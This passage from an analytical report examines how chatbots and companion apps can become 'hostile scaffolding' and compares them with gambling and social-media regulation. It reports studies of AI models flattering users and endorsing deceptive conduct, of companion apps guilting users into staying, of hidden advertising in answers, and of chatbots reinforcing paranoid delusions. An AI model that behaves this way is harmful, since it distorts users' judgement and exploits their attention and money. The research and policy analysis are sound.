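1. Dependence: the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the system produced.
2. Commitment: the person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
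3. Persistence: the belief goes on guiding the person later and in other situations.

In one of their examples, a user asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with a romantic partner. If the chatbot only helps with the wording, the user has offloaded only the drafting. But suppose the reply adds that the partner's lateness was inconsiderate. The user comes to believe that the partner doesn't respect them, which meets the dependence condition, and starts an argument, which meets the commitment condition. If the user still sees the lateness as disrespect a month later, the belief has persisted, and by then it may support other beliefs, such as that the relationship was never serious. The user may think they reached these conclusions on their own, although the chatbot had only their side of the story.

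Guingrich and colleagues contrast this with belief delegation, in which a person asks for the arguments for and against a policy and then makes up their own mind. The boundary is blurred because the chatbot's choice of arguments can determine what the person decides. Guingrich and colleagues first require all three conditions, then allow that the first two may be enough. The looser version seems better because someone can act on the advice the same day, for example by ending a relationship.

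People have always taken beliefs from each other, but millions of people use a handful of chatbots, so a change to one model can push many people's beliefs in the same direction, while a friend with poor judgement misleads far fewer. Guingrich and colleagues think a chatbot is different because it generates a claim instead of passing on one that somebody already holds. This is a smaller difference, since a friend can also come up with a new interpretation on the spot. Chatbots that store earlier conversations are also more likely to produce replies that fit what the user already thinks.

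Belief offloading is a deep form of reliance, but like other deep scaffolding it can be benign. Someone who learns from a chatbot not to mix bleach with ammonia, and never does, is better off. For the reliance to be hostile, the provider has to gain from beliefs or decisions that serve the user badly. That could happen through model training, conversation design, or advertising.

### Flattery learned from users' approval

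Developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it using people's ratings of its replies. Suppose 100 people compare two replies to a man who has quarrelled with his sister. One reply says he had every right to be angry, and the other suggests that he apologise. If 60 people prefer the first, a model trained only to win approval would learn to give that reply every time rather than 60% of the time, even if the other 40 people had better judgement. Developers usually limit how much this training can change a model, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

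Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, explain why ratings would lean this way. People prefer information that supports what they already believe, and they tend to reason towards comforting conclusions. A thumbs-up is therefore an imperfect measure of whether a reply was good for the user, and a model can become less helpful as it gets better at earning approval. Researchers call the result sycophancy. Users typically underestimate it, according to Dohnány and colleagues, so few will correct for it.

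In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered people too much. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but trials with ordinary users had gone well.

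In a paper first released in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading AI models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments, with 1,604 people in total, to measure how this flattery affects people. Those who used a flattering model became more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Yet they rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Because the researchers controlled which model each person used, they could conclude that the flattery caused these differences. However, the experiments measured only what people intended to do, not whether they later made peace with anyone.

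Chatbot flattery comes close to meeting all the criteria for hostile scaffolding. A person who asks whether they were in the wrong has a local interest in a fair answer. Flattery undermines that interest but makes them more likely to return, so the company gains from the harm. The company also shapes the model. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) describes a loop in which training moves the model towards what users prefer, while users are drawn towards what the model reinforces. As with engagement ranking, this can happen without anyone intending it.

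It is less clear that flattery is profitable in the long run. A customer who discovers that a chatbot praises every business plan has less reason to consult it about the next one, and OpenAI withdrew a flattering model that many users had liked. The case for calling a chatbot hostile is strongest when the company knows that it misleads people about themselves and leaves it that way because they come back. If the company removes the flattery as soon as it finds out, the flattery was a mistake rather than exploitation. Someone who only wants cheering up after a bad day may be getting what they asked for.

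### Keeping the conversation going

Whether a provider gains from a longer conversation depends on how it makes money. Suppose, as an invented example, that a subscriber pays $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent. The company keeps $5 from a subscriber who receives 1,500 replies a month and $17 from one who receives 300, so it does better from the one who talks less, as long as both keep paying. It still benefits if customers grow attached, because they are then less likely to cancel. A company that sells advertising has a more direct reason to prolong each conversation, just as a social media company gains when people spend longer on its app.

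Companion apps are chatbots that companies offer as friends, partners or characters to talk to. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first released in 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. Roughly four in ten replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. Some tried to make the user feel guilty, some hinted at something the user would miss, and others described the character holding the user back. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, replies like these increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, partly because people usually write little after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did.

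These replies resemble the vouchers that casinos offer to gamblers who are about to quit, except that the company doesn't have to predict who is about to leave, because the user has just said so. They are among the best candidates in any chatbot for hostile scaffolding of the decision about when to stop, since the user has already decided, the reply interferes with that decision, and the company controls what the app produces.

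One reason for caution is that the same tactics made people in the experiments more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, so the company may lose more than it gains. Another is that a language model could have picked up clinging farewells from romantic fiction without anyone choosing them. But one of the six apps, a wellness app called Flourish, showed no sign of these tactics, so a company can evidently avoid them. If a company discovers such replies and keeps them because people stay longer, the replies are hostile even if nobody planned them.

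### Advertising and paid recommendations

Guingrich and colleagues also imagine a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. The chatbot suggests Waitrose, a relatively expensive supermarket, and the newcomer gets into the habit of shopping there. Months later, a friend points out that Aldi is cheaper and would have suited them better. Nobody paid for the chatbot's suggestion, so the advice is merely poor.

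Now suppose the supermarket pays the chatbot's provider £5 for each new customer, and the newcomer spends £8 a week more there than they would have at Aldi. After a year they have lost £416, and the provider has earned £5 for steering them there. That would be hostile scaffolding, and deeper than a poster in a shop window, because the newcomer left the comparison to the chatbot and the supermarket has bought the result. They never see which shops the chatbot passed over or why.

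People may not notice paid recommendations of this kind. Brian Tang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 179 people to use a chatbot with no advertising, one that worked labelled advertisements into its answers, or one that worked in unlabelled advertisements. Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and rated answers with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive.

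The large providers have taken different approaches to advertising. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised to label them, place them below the answer and keep them from influencing it. Anthropic said the following month that its chatbot, Claude, would carry no advertising. Meta had announced in 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to help choose the advertisements they see on its other services, such as Facebook and Instagram.

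When a chatbot compares supermarkets honestly and shows a labelled advertisement below its answer, the advertisement is not hostile to the user, because the comparison still serves them. They may even find the advertisement useful. But advertising income gives the company a reason to prolong conversations and, over time, to avoid answers that offend its advertisers. Outsiders would find this avoidance hard to detect, because two people who ask the same question can get different answers anyway. An investigator would have to repeat many questions before and after an advertising deal and look for a shift in what the chatbot recommends.

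### Chatbots as friends

Some people rely on chatbots for company as well as advice. The newsletter article *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* describes a survey of users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner.

Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne (2026), in *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness*, apply Timms and Spurrett's concept to these relationships. They argue that chatbot friends shape how people behave elsewhere in their lives, and that this harms users, who become addictively dependent, risk losing social and moral skills, and are likely to become less motivated to seek out other people. The arrangement is hostile as well as harmful because the company that built the chatbot profits from it. Each of these claims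 needs its own evidence.

Some evidence supports the claim about dependency. Scientific American describes research by Linnea Laestadius and colleagues on nearly 600 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 about the companion app Replika. Many users praised the app for support with mental health problems, and several thought it better than real friends because it listened without judging. Laestadius warned that being able to have one's feelings validated 24 hours a day carries a serious risk of dependency.

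In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the app more intensively at first were more likely to still be using it. They also told it more about themselves and relied on it more for companionship. But 108 of the 439, about a quarter, had stopped using it.

Continued use isn't the same as dependence, since people also keep seeing friends they like. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* criticises the questionnaires used to tell the two apart. Many adapt questions from scales for addiction to social media or smartphones, and some may confuse emotional dependence with relying on a tool to get work done. In one trial summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), word games were more habit-forming than an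 AI companion.

The argument about lost skills is plausible but has less evidence. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) points out that a chatbot can keep the same tone throughout a conversation and that a user can set it to agree with everything. Friends get tired, take offence and have troubles of their own, and people learn tact and patience partly by dealing with this. Someone who talks only to a chatbot would miss that practice, but someone who also spends time with friends would not. Cheng and colleagues' finding that flattery makes people less willing to repair a conflict is relevant to moral skill, but it concerns a change of attitude after brief use, not the loss of an ability.

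Companion apps might even improve some people's conversation skills. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) suggests that people with social anxiety or autism could use the apps to practise conversation and then apply what they learn with other people. Whether they then talk to other people would largely determine if the app was benign scaffolding for learning to converse or a substitute for human conversation.

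Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that AI companions can exploit vulnerable users. For a companion to be hostile, the company has to gain from making its users' lives worse, for example because people who see less of their friends need the app more. Making money from lonely customers is not enough, since a firm that sells heating also makes money from people who are cold. The manipulative farewells are the best evidence of hostility, because the company gains precisely when the user fails to leave. For a companion app without such features, Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne's conclusion depends on whether the app draws people away from each other.

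The philosopher Grace Helton would object to some of these relationships even if they had no such effect. In *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* (2026), she argues that friends care about each other for the other's own sake, and that language models can neither give nor receive this kind of care. She concludes that relationships with them that mimic friendship in a certain way are bad in themselves. If she is right, a company that sells imitation friendship profits directly from something bad for its customers. But her claim rests on a particular view of what makes a life go well, and a widower who knows his chatbot doesn't care about him, and enjoys the conversation anyway, might reasonably reject it.

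### Loneliness and time with other people

Surveys often find that people who use chatbots for company are lonelier. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third said they had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers said they couldn't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. Around 93% of the young people had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those who had used AI as a companion must also have had a close friend in person.

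Other surveys suggest that both directions are possible. The scoping review cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that linked chatbot use and loneliness in each direction. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* mentions a large study of Japanese adults which found that AI companion users reported higher well-being, with the strongest link among the very lonely. This might mean that companions help the people who need them most, but it is also a correlation and calls for the same caution as the findings less favorable to companions.

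Following the same people over time, as Zhang and colleagues did, helps a little. People who were more involved with Character.AI at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This fits the idea that the app replaces human company, but the connection was weak. People who used the app one standard deviation more intensively spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, which in turn went with a drop of only about 0.02 in well-being. The second survey measured app use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so people may have turned to the app because they were already seeing less of their friends. Almost two-thirds of the original participants had also dropped out.

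Researchers need to assign chatbot use at random to find out how it affects people. Zhang and colleagues cite mostly short-term studies, by De Freitas and others, which suggest that AI companions can reduce loneliness. A longer trial randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days, and found no overall difference in loneliness or in relationships with other people. People who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it that way reported that it had a larger influence on their dealings with others.

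In a better-known trial in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk. The finding about heavy use is therefore a correlation, though it is often cited as evidence that heavy use causes loneliness. Cathy Fang, one of the researchers, told AI Frontiers for *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* that future studies could add a comparison group without AI.

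Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away from people who already used it. In 2026 they recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had had an account for at least a month. They asked 306 of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes.

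The people who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people were still answering questions by then. Their mood and the time they spent working did not change significantly. The effect was larger for people with older accounts, but did not depend on how many minutes a day they normally used AI.

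Some of the participants' explanations were mundane. About 8% of those who had given up AI for two weeks described asking people for things they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. They got recipes from relatives, for example, or thought through a problem with a colleague. Another 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. The people in these examples still wanted human company, but using chatbots had given them fewer small occasions for it, because a chatbot is quicker than a phone call and always available. This differs from the loss of motivation that Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne describe, though it could also lead to people spending evenings alone.

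The trial's weaknesses matter because the effect is so small. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who expect a break from technology to do them good may report that it did. Those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn a bonus of $80, compared with $5.71 for the others. The dropout rate was higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%), and about a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had broken the rules. Still, the trial provides better evidence than any survey does that chatbots can reduce contact between people.

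Someone who asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe instead of calling their mother gets the recipe but misses a conversation. The provider gains from the question but gains nothing extra from the missed call. By Timms's classification, this makes ChatGPT harmful scaffolding at most, rather than hostile, and for many users the time saved may be worth more than what they lose. It would be hostile if the provider learned that suggesting a call to a relative reduced loneliness, then dropped the suggestion because it made people use the chatbot less.

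### Mistakes that profit nobody

If a chatbot invents a train time and someone misses a train, the chatbot is unreliable rather than hostile, because its provider gains nothing from the error and may lose a customer. The same goes for most wrong dates, faulty sums and made-up references. Hostility indicates whether the provider has a reason to leave a problem alone. It is a poor guide to how dangerous a chatbot is, since a confident error about a medicine can do far more damage than an advertisement.

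When a chatbot reinforces someone's delusions, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is a mistake or an incentive. Dohnány and colleagues, two of whom have seen such patients in British mental health clinics, describe a feedback loop. A frightened person writes that their co-workers are plotting against them. The chatbot sympathises and treats the plot as real, the person becomes more certain, and their next message pushes the chatbot's next reply further in the same direction. Psychiatrists use the term "folie à deux" for two people who share and strengthen a delusion.

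To see whether the loop was possible, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One played a worker with some degree of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personalities, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Over ten turns, more paranoia on either side led to more on the other. No human took part, and the researchers had told some of the simulated chatbots to encourage paranoia. The result therefore shows how such a loop could work but doesn't measure how often real users fall into one.

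The agreeableness that feeds some users' delusions also wins approval from everyone else, so a company may have a reason to keep it even though no company wants its customers to become psychotic and a public tragedy is very bad for business. Some of the harm may also be an accident of training. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which training chatbots to be more empathetic unintentionally made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and confirm users' false beliefs. One way to separate the two causes is to ask whether fixing the problem would drive users away. If a company could stop its chatbot from endorsing delusions without losing any users, the fault is technical and the company has every reason to fix it. If the fix would make the chatbot less popular with millions of people who enjoy its agreement, the company's interests conflict with those of its most vulnerable users.

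Many uses of chatbots raise no such conflict. Psychiatric Times suggests that chatbots can help older people keep appointments and manage their medication. A useful reminder to take a pill benefits both the user and the provider. A student who asks for the best objections to her essay, or a man who rehearses a difficult phone call, is also using benign scaffolding, provided that the advice is sound. But the same app might try to keep the man talking when he says goodnight that evening, by asking why he is leaving so soon.

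## What protects users

When a man says goodnight to his chatbot, it asks why he is leaving so soon. He could choose a bedtime in advance and have his phone enforce it, the company could remove the question, or a regulator could penalise the company for keeping it. The first defence acts on the user, the second on the chatbot, and the third on the company's incentives.

### Limits set in advance

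People can protect themselves by deciding before temptation arises, as a gambler does by leaving a bank card at home. Time limits worked this way in a 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, where they cut social media use by 16%.

Voluntary limits on gambling sites have had less success. In 2019 Ekaterina Ivanova and colleagues reported a trial with more than 4,000 customers of a Nordic gambling company, in which they prompted some at random to set a deposit limit. The prompted customers were far more likely to set one, but over the next three months they lost about as much as the others. Many may have chosen limits they were never going to reach, such as €1,000 a month for someone who loses €200.

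In Great Britain, anyone can exclude themselves from online gambling by joining a free register called GAMSTOP. Every licensed gambling site must then block them for six months, one year or five years, so they can't reverse the decision on impulse. But a register can't keep people off sites that ignore it. In a Swedish survey published in 2020, 38% of online gamblers who had joined the national register said they had gambled anyway.

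Blocking tools can also work by adding a short delay. An app called one sec makes people wait a few seconds when they try to open an app such as Instagram, then asks whether they still want to. David Grüning and colleagues (2023) followed 280 of its users for six weeks. They gave up on 36% of their attempts to open the apps they had chosen to restrict, and by the sixth week they were making 37% fewer attempts. The study had no comparison group, its participants had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, and one of the researchers had developed it. A separate experiment by the same team helps explain the effect. Giving people the option to cancel had the largest influence and the delay also helped, but a message asking them to reflect did not.

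### Prompts to reflect

Other prompts have worked better, at least when people are learning or writing with AI. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, asked 704 people to practise sums with fractions and then take a test without help. Most practised with an AI assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only on request. Between exercises, some saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their skills. Some could earn 10 points for a correct answer reached alone or with general guidance, but only 1 if they had requested the whole solution.

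The feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a full answer (an odds ratio of 0.47) and improved their test results (an odds ratio of 1.51). At those ratios, someone who would otherwise have asked for half the answers would ask for about 32% of them, and someone who would have got half the test right would get about 60%. The researchers found no evidence that the points made a difference.

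Feedback also leaves the choice with the user. Maier and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which school students with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice but worse in a later exam. An assistant that withheld full answers prevented this loss. But other studies suggest that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and people can often get the answer from another chatbot.

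Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, asked 297 workers to write two briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, prompts required about half of them to say what they wanted to achieve and break the task into parts before the AI started a draft. Their briefs were better, and so were the ones they wrote next without the prompts. There was also some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later. The researchers had not registered their analysis plan in advance, and a single session can't show whether the habit lasts.

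The workers who saw the prompts nevertheless rated the AI as less helpful and more demanding. A company that adjusts its assistant to please users would tend to remove such prompts, so users may not be able to rely on companies to add them voluntarily.

Both experiments used honest assistants and showed that prompts can get people to do more of the thinking themselves, which would leave less of it for a hostile tool to corrupt. Neither tested whether prompts help people notice that a tool is working against them.

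### Why vigilance is a weak defence

Spot-checking offers limited protection against a tool that rarely misleads its users. Suppose a tool gives a misleading answer that benefits its provider once in every 100 questions, and a user checks one answer in 20 against an independent source. After 1,000 questions, the user has checked about 50 answers and received about ten misleading ones. The chance that they checked none of those ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That chance is higher if the provider can predict which answers people check.

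Checking also requires something to check against. A shopper can look up a price, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a friend treated them badly has nowhere to look up the answer. Vigilance helps even less against something like a cigarette, which deceives nobody. Even a specific warning may come too late, as it did for most of the Waterloo students.

Vigilance works better when people share what they find. One customer who tests the timber merchant's slide rule against an accurate one can warn all the others. Personalised feeds and chatbots can treat each user differently, so somebody has to collect and compare many people's results. Regulators and researchers can do this if they have access to the data, but individual users usually can't.

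### Removing or slowing a feature

Changing a tool's structure protects people who never think about protecting themselves. It also tests this report's earlier claims, because if a feature keeps people gambling, they should gamble less without it.

Since October 2021, Great Britain's Gambling Commission has required each game on an online slot to last at least 2.5 seconds. It has banned autoplay, features that speed up play (such as stop buttons), and effects that celebrate a return no bigger than the stake. Slots must also show players how long they have played and how much they have won or lost.

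A video slot that takes 1.5 seconds a spin allows 2,400 spins an hour, and the speed limit of 2.5 seconds a spin cuts that to 1,440. With a £1 stake and a house edge of 5%, the average loss for someone playing at full speed falls from £120 an hour to £72. Players could offset this by betting more or playing for longer. In a review published in 2023, the Commission reported that play had become less intense and that stakes had not risen to compensate. But all the rules began on the same day, so the review can't show which of them worked. Pandemic restrictions had also ended not long before, which changed how people spent their evenings.

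In spring 2025 Britain also limited stakes on online slots to £5 a spin for adults aged 25 and over and £2 for those aged 18 to 24. Revenue from online slots was still higher in April to June 2025 than a year earlier, according to the Commission. This doesn't mean the limits failed, since most spins already cost far less than £5 and the number of customers was growing. But a player who bets £5 every 2.5 seconds at a 5% house edge still loses an average of £360 an hour.

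Louise Sharpe and colleagues (2005) tested some of these features separately by modifying machines in clubs and hotels in Sydney, where several hundred gamblers played with their own money. When the researchers lowered the maximum bet from $10 to $1, people played for less time, made fewer bets and lost less. They found little evidence that slowing the reels or refusing notes larger than $20 helped. But they slowed the reels only from 3.5 seconds to 5, so slowing newer games, which are much faster, might still help.

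In July 2006, Norway banned slot machines from taking banknotes. Players had to feed in coins, which restored some of the pauses that casinos had removed. Marianne Hansen and Ingeborg Rossow compared surveys of Norwegian teenagers from before and after the ban. After it, teenagers played slot machines about 20% less often, and the share with gambling problems also fell by about 20%. The study had no comparison country, and teenagers with little cash may have reacted more strongly than adults. The teenagers also gambled less overall, which suggests that they didn't simply switch to other games.

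A year later, Norway removed the machines altogether. In 2009 the state-owned company Norsk Tipping introduced new ones that work only with a personal card and enforce loss limits. Since 2016 nobody has been able to lose more than 20,000 kroner a month (roughly £1,500) across the company's games. Players can also set a lower limit for themselves.

National surveys classed 0.9% of Norwegians as problem gamblers in 2015, 1.4% in 2019 and 0.6% in 2022. These figures are weak evidence of the loss limit's effect, because the rate rose and then fell while the limit was in force. Norway also restricted advertising and payments to foreign gambling sites, and the pandemic came between the last two surveys. A loss limit caps how much a player can lose to one company, but whether it reduces gambling problems depends partly on how many people move to foreign sites that don't apply it.

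### Making exploitation less profitable

A company that removes one feature may look for another that does the same job. Changing its incentives could discourage it from looking, but even a large fine deters little if regulators seldom impose it. The invented app described earlier earned an extra $122 million a year by keeping each user for one more minute a day. Suppose the company has a turnover of $20 billion and risks a fine of 6% of it, or $1.2 billion. If it has a one in twenty chance of paying the fine, the expected cost is $60 million, and the change is still worth making. If the chance is one in five, the expected cost is $240 million, and the change is no longer worth making.

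Fines also require a rule that defines wrongdoing. In *Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design*, Johanna Gunawan and colleagues argue that current laws on dark patterns lack a clear underlying value and a workable threshold for wrongdoing. They also think the law focuses too much on single choices by individuals and misses harms that are tiny for each person but large in total. For example, the invented app takes only a few hours a year from each user, which is hardly worth a lawsuit, but the total is about 600 million hours.

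The proposed rule against self-dealing through design would still allow companies to profit. A map app could charge for directions, but it couldn't secretly send drivers past shops that had paid for the traffic. The rule is close to the requirement that, in hostile scaffolding, the gain comes from harming the user. Courts already decide similar questions about trustees and financial advisers.

In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised a related proposal to give online platforms duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and Khan and Pozen argued that if most of a company's income depends on holding people's attention, it can't easily be loyal to users as well. A duty of loyalty might therefore stop a company from adding one manipulative feature but leave its business model unchanged.

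*The ethics of extension* (Stronge, 2026) proposes changing who owns the tools. Stronge argues that if phones and software are part of our minds, a few companies own a stake in how we think. He wants public funding, open standards and cooperative ownership for technologies that serve basic functions such as memory, and suggests a public AI agency modelled on a health service. He also takes up the philosopher Seth Lazar's proposal for AI systems that run on people's own devices, under their control, and deal with online platforms for them.

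Running software locally would remove one condition for hostility, because the provider could no longer change the tool after people had come to depend on it. The developer could still build in a fault beforehand, as the timber merchant did. Public ownership is a less certain protection. A government agency runs Ontario's slot machines, and those machines had virtual reels, and they clustered near misses and celebrated losses. Norway's state company, by contrast, enforces strict limits. A public owner can also come to depend on the revenue, so how it must use the money and who supervises it may matter more than public ownership itself.

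### Where the law stands in December 2026

The European Union's Digital Services Act already covers some addictive features. It requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law through features such as endless scrolling, which could put people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission wanted changes to the app and could fine TikTok's parent company up to 6% of its global turnover. TikTok called the findings false and said it would challenge them.

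The Commission published further findings about minors in July. In November it added findings about the "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed keeps recommending videos similar to one a user has watched, for instance about sadness or body image. Isola points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) that this could affect other large platforms with similar feeds. All three sets of findings are preliminary, so they don't yet oblige TikTok to change anything.

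On 11 November the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. It and another recent proposal, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Neither proposal is law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act. Its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

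The proposal would ban manipulative interfaces for any business that deals with consumers online. Under a milder rule for addictive features, companies would have to let people switch off features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks, as well as certain AI interactions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that this rule covers features designed to encourage compulsive use and those that a company could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. Like the criteria for hostile scaffolding, the rule therefore doesn't depend on proving intent. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome a clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. The law would then cover a user's decision about when to stop, even when no money changes hands.

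Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that an off switch leaves the work to the user. The Commission had considered requiring companies to turn addictive features off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She expects companies to make the choice so tiresome that people blame the law, as happened with cookie banners. Among those who told the Commission they supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to have the features off by default.

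One worry is that making autoplay opt-in would hurt business models. If a company would lose a lot of money this way, some of that money probably comes from viewing people wouldn't choose. But the loss doesn't show how much, because most people leave settings alone, so the company would also lose viewing they enjoy.

In the United States, courts have moved faster than Congress. Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have focused on design. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports a verdict in New Mexico the day before. In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction'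 Verdict* (2026) and Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies have appealed, according to a July report by NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

Six million dollars is a trivial sum for either company, but thousands of similar cases are pending. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) describes a federal trial that began in August, in which California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to argue that Meta had broken their consumer protection laws. Within days, Meta settled with the states for $17 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). That sum is large enough to affect a company's decisions, but because the case ended without a verdict, it didn't establish which features are unlawful.

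States have also begun to regulate chatbots. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, counts almost 100 bills in more than 30 states this year, and 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. Earlier laws in New York and California require companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user isn't talking to a person. California requires similar reminders for users the company knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break.

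These reminders tell users that a companion is software, which many already know. Someone can know this and still find it hard to leave when the companion pleads with them to stay. An early draft of California's law would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that part. JCOTS recommends that Virginia regulate design features instead of content. The features it links to emotional harm include flattery, replies that prolong a conversation, and weak ways of ending one. It admits that there is little evidence so far that these features cause harm across the population, but argues that waiting for proof was a mistake with social media.

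### The case against protecting people

Most of these rules restrict things that some adults want. Many regular gamblers like fast play, and a rich gambler may not mind losing £2,000 a month. A viewer may be glad that the next episode starts by itself. The usual objection to paternalism is that such people know more about their own lives than a regulator does, and that a rule written for people who struggle also binds everyone else.

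Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, accept that companies can exploit people with chatbots that simulate affection, and that children and people in crisis need protection. But they object that regulators, companies and clinicians have begun to presume that anyone with a close relationship to an AI is confused, and to treat that person's own account of it as a symptom. By their account, OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many protested because the conversations mattered to them, and commentators cited the protests as proof of dangerous dependency. Bye and Kuhlmann think this presumption harms neurodivergent and isolated people most, because they sometimes have only an AI to talk to.

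China now has a broad rule that forbids companies to engineer emotional dependence. Major platforms responded by removing their AI companions altogether, which cut millions of users off from conversations they had built up.

Bye and Kuhlmann regard such restrictions as a threat to cognitive liberty, people's freedom to think in their own way. The extended mind thesis strengthens the objection, because if an AI is part of how someone reasons, a government that takes it away has interfered with that person's thinking. Even if the AI is only a tool, its user loses an ability they relied on.

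The argument from cognitive liberty applies to companies as well as governments. If taking away someone's AI interferes with their thinking, so does secretly changing it to favour an advertiser. OpenAI retired GPT-4o without any regulator ordering it to. Someone who values cognitive liberty therefore has reason to oppose bans on AI companions, but also to want rules on how providers may change or withdraw them, such as requiring advance notice and a way for users to keep their records.

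Several remedies largely avoid the objection because they restrict what the provider does to people and leave their choices open. Players can still make the same bets if a slot machine no longer plays celebratory effects after losses. If a companion app may not use guilt to keep people talking, they can still talk for as long as they like. Limits people choose for themselves enforce their own decisions, and anyone who wants a feature that is off by default can turn it on. A duty of loyalty also largely avoids the objection, provided courts judge the company's conduct and not the customer's taste.

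Compulsory loss limits, minimum spin times and bans on whole products stop some people from doing what they have knowingly chosen, so justifying them requires evidence that the harm to others is serious and that milder measures don't work. They are easier to justify for children, whose choices adults already restrict, and for gambling, where a few people can lose far more than they can afford. They are much harder to justify for adults who use companion chatbots. A ban would end the replies meant to keep the man from going to bed, but he would also lose the chatbot he used to rehearse his phone call.
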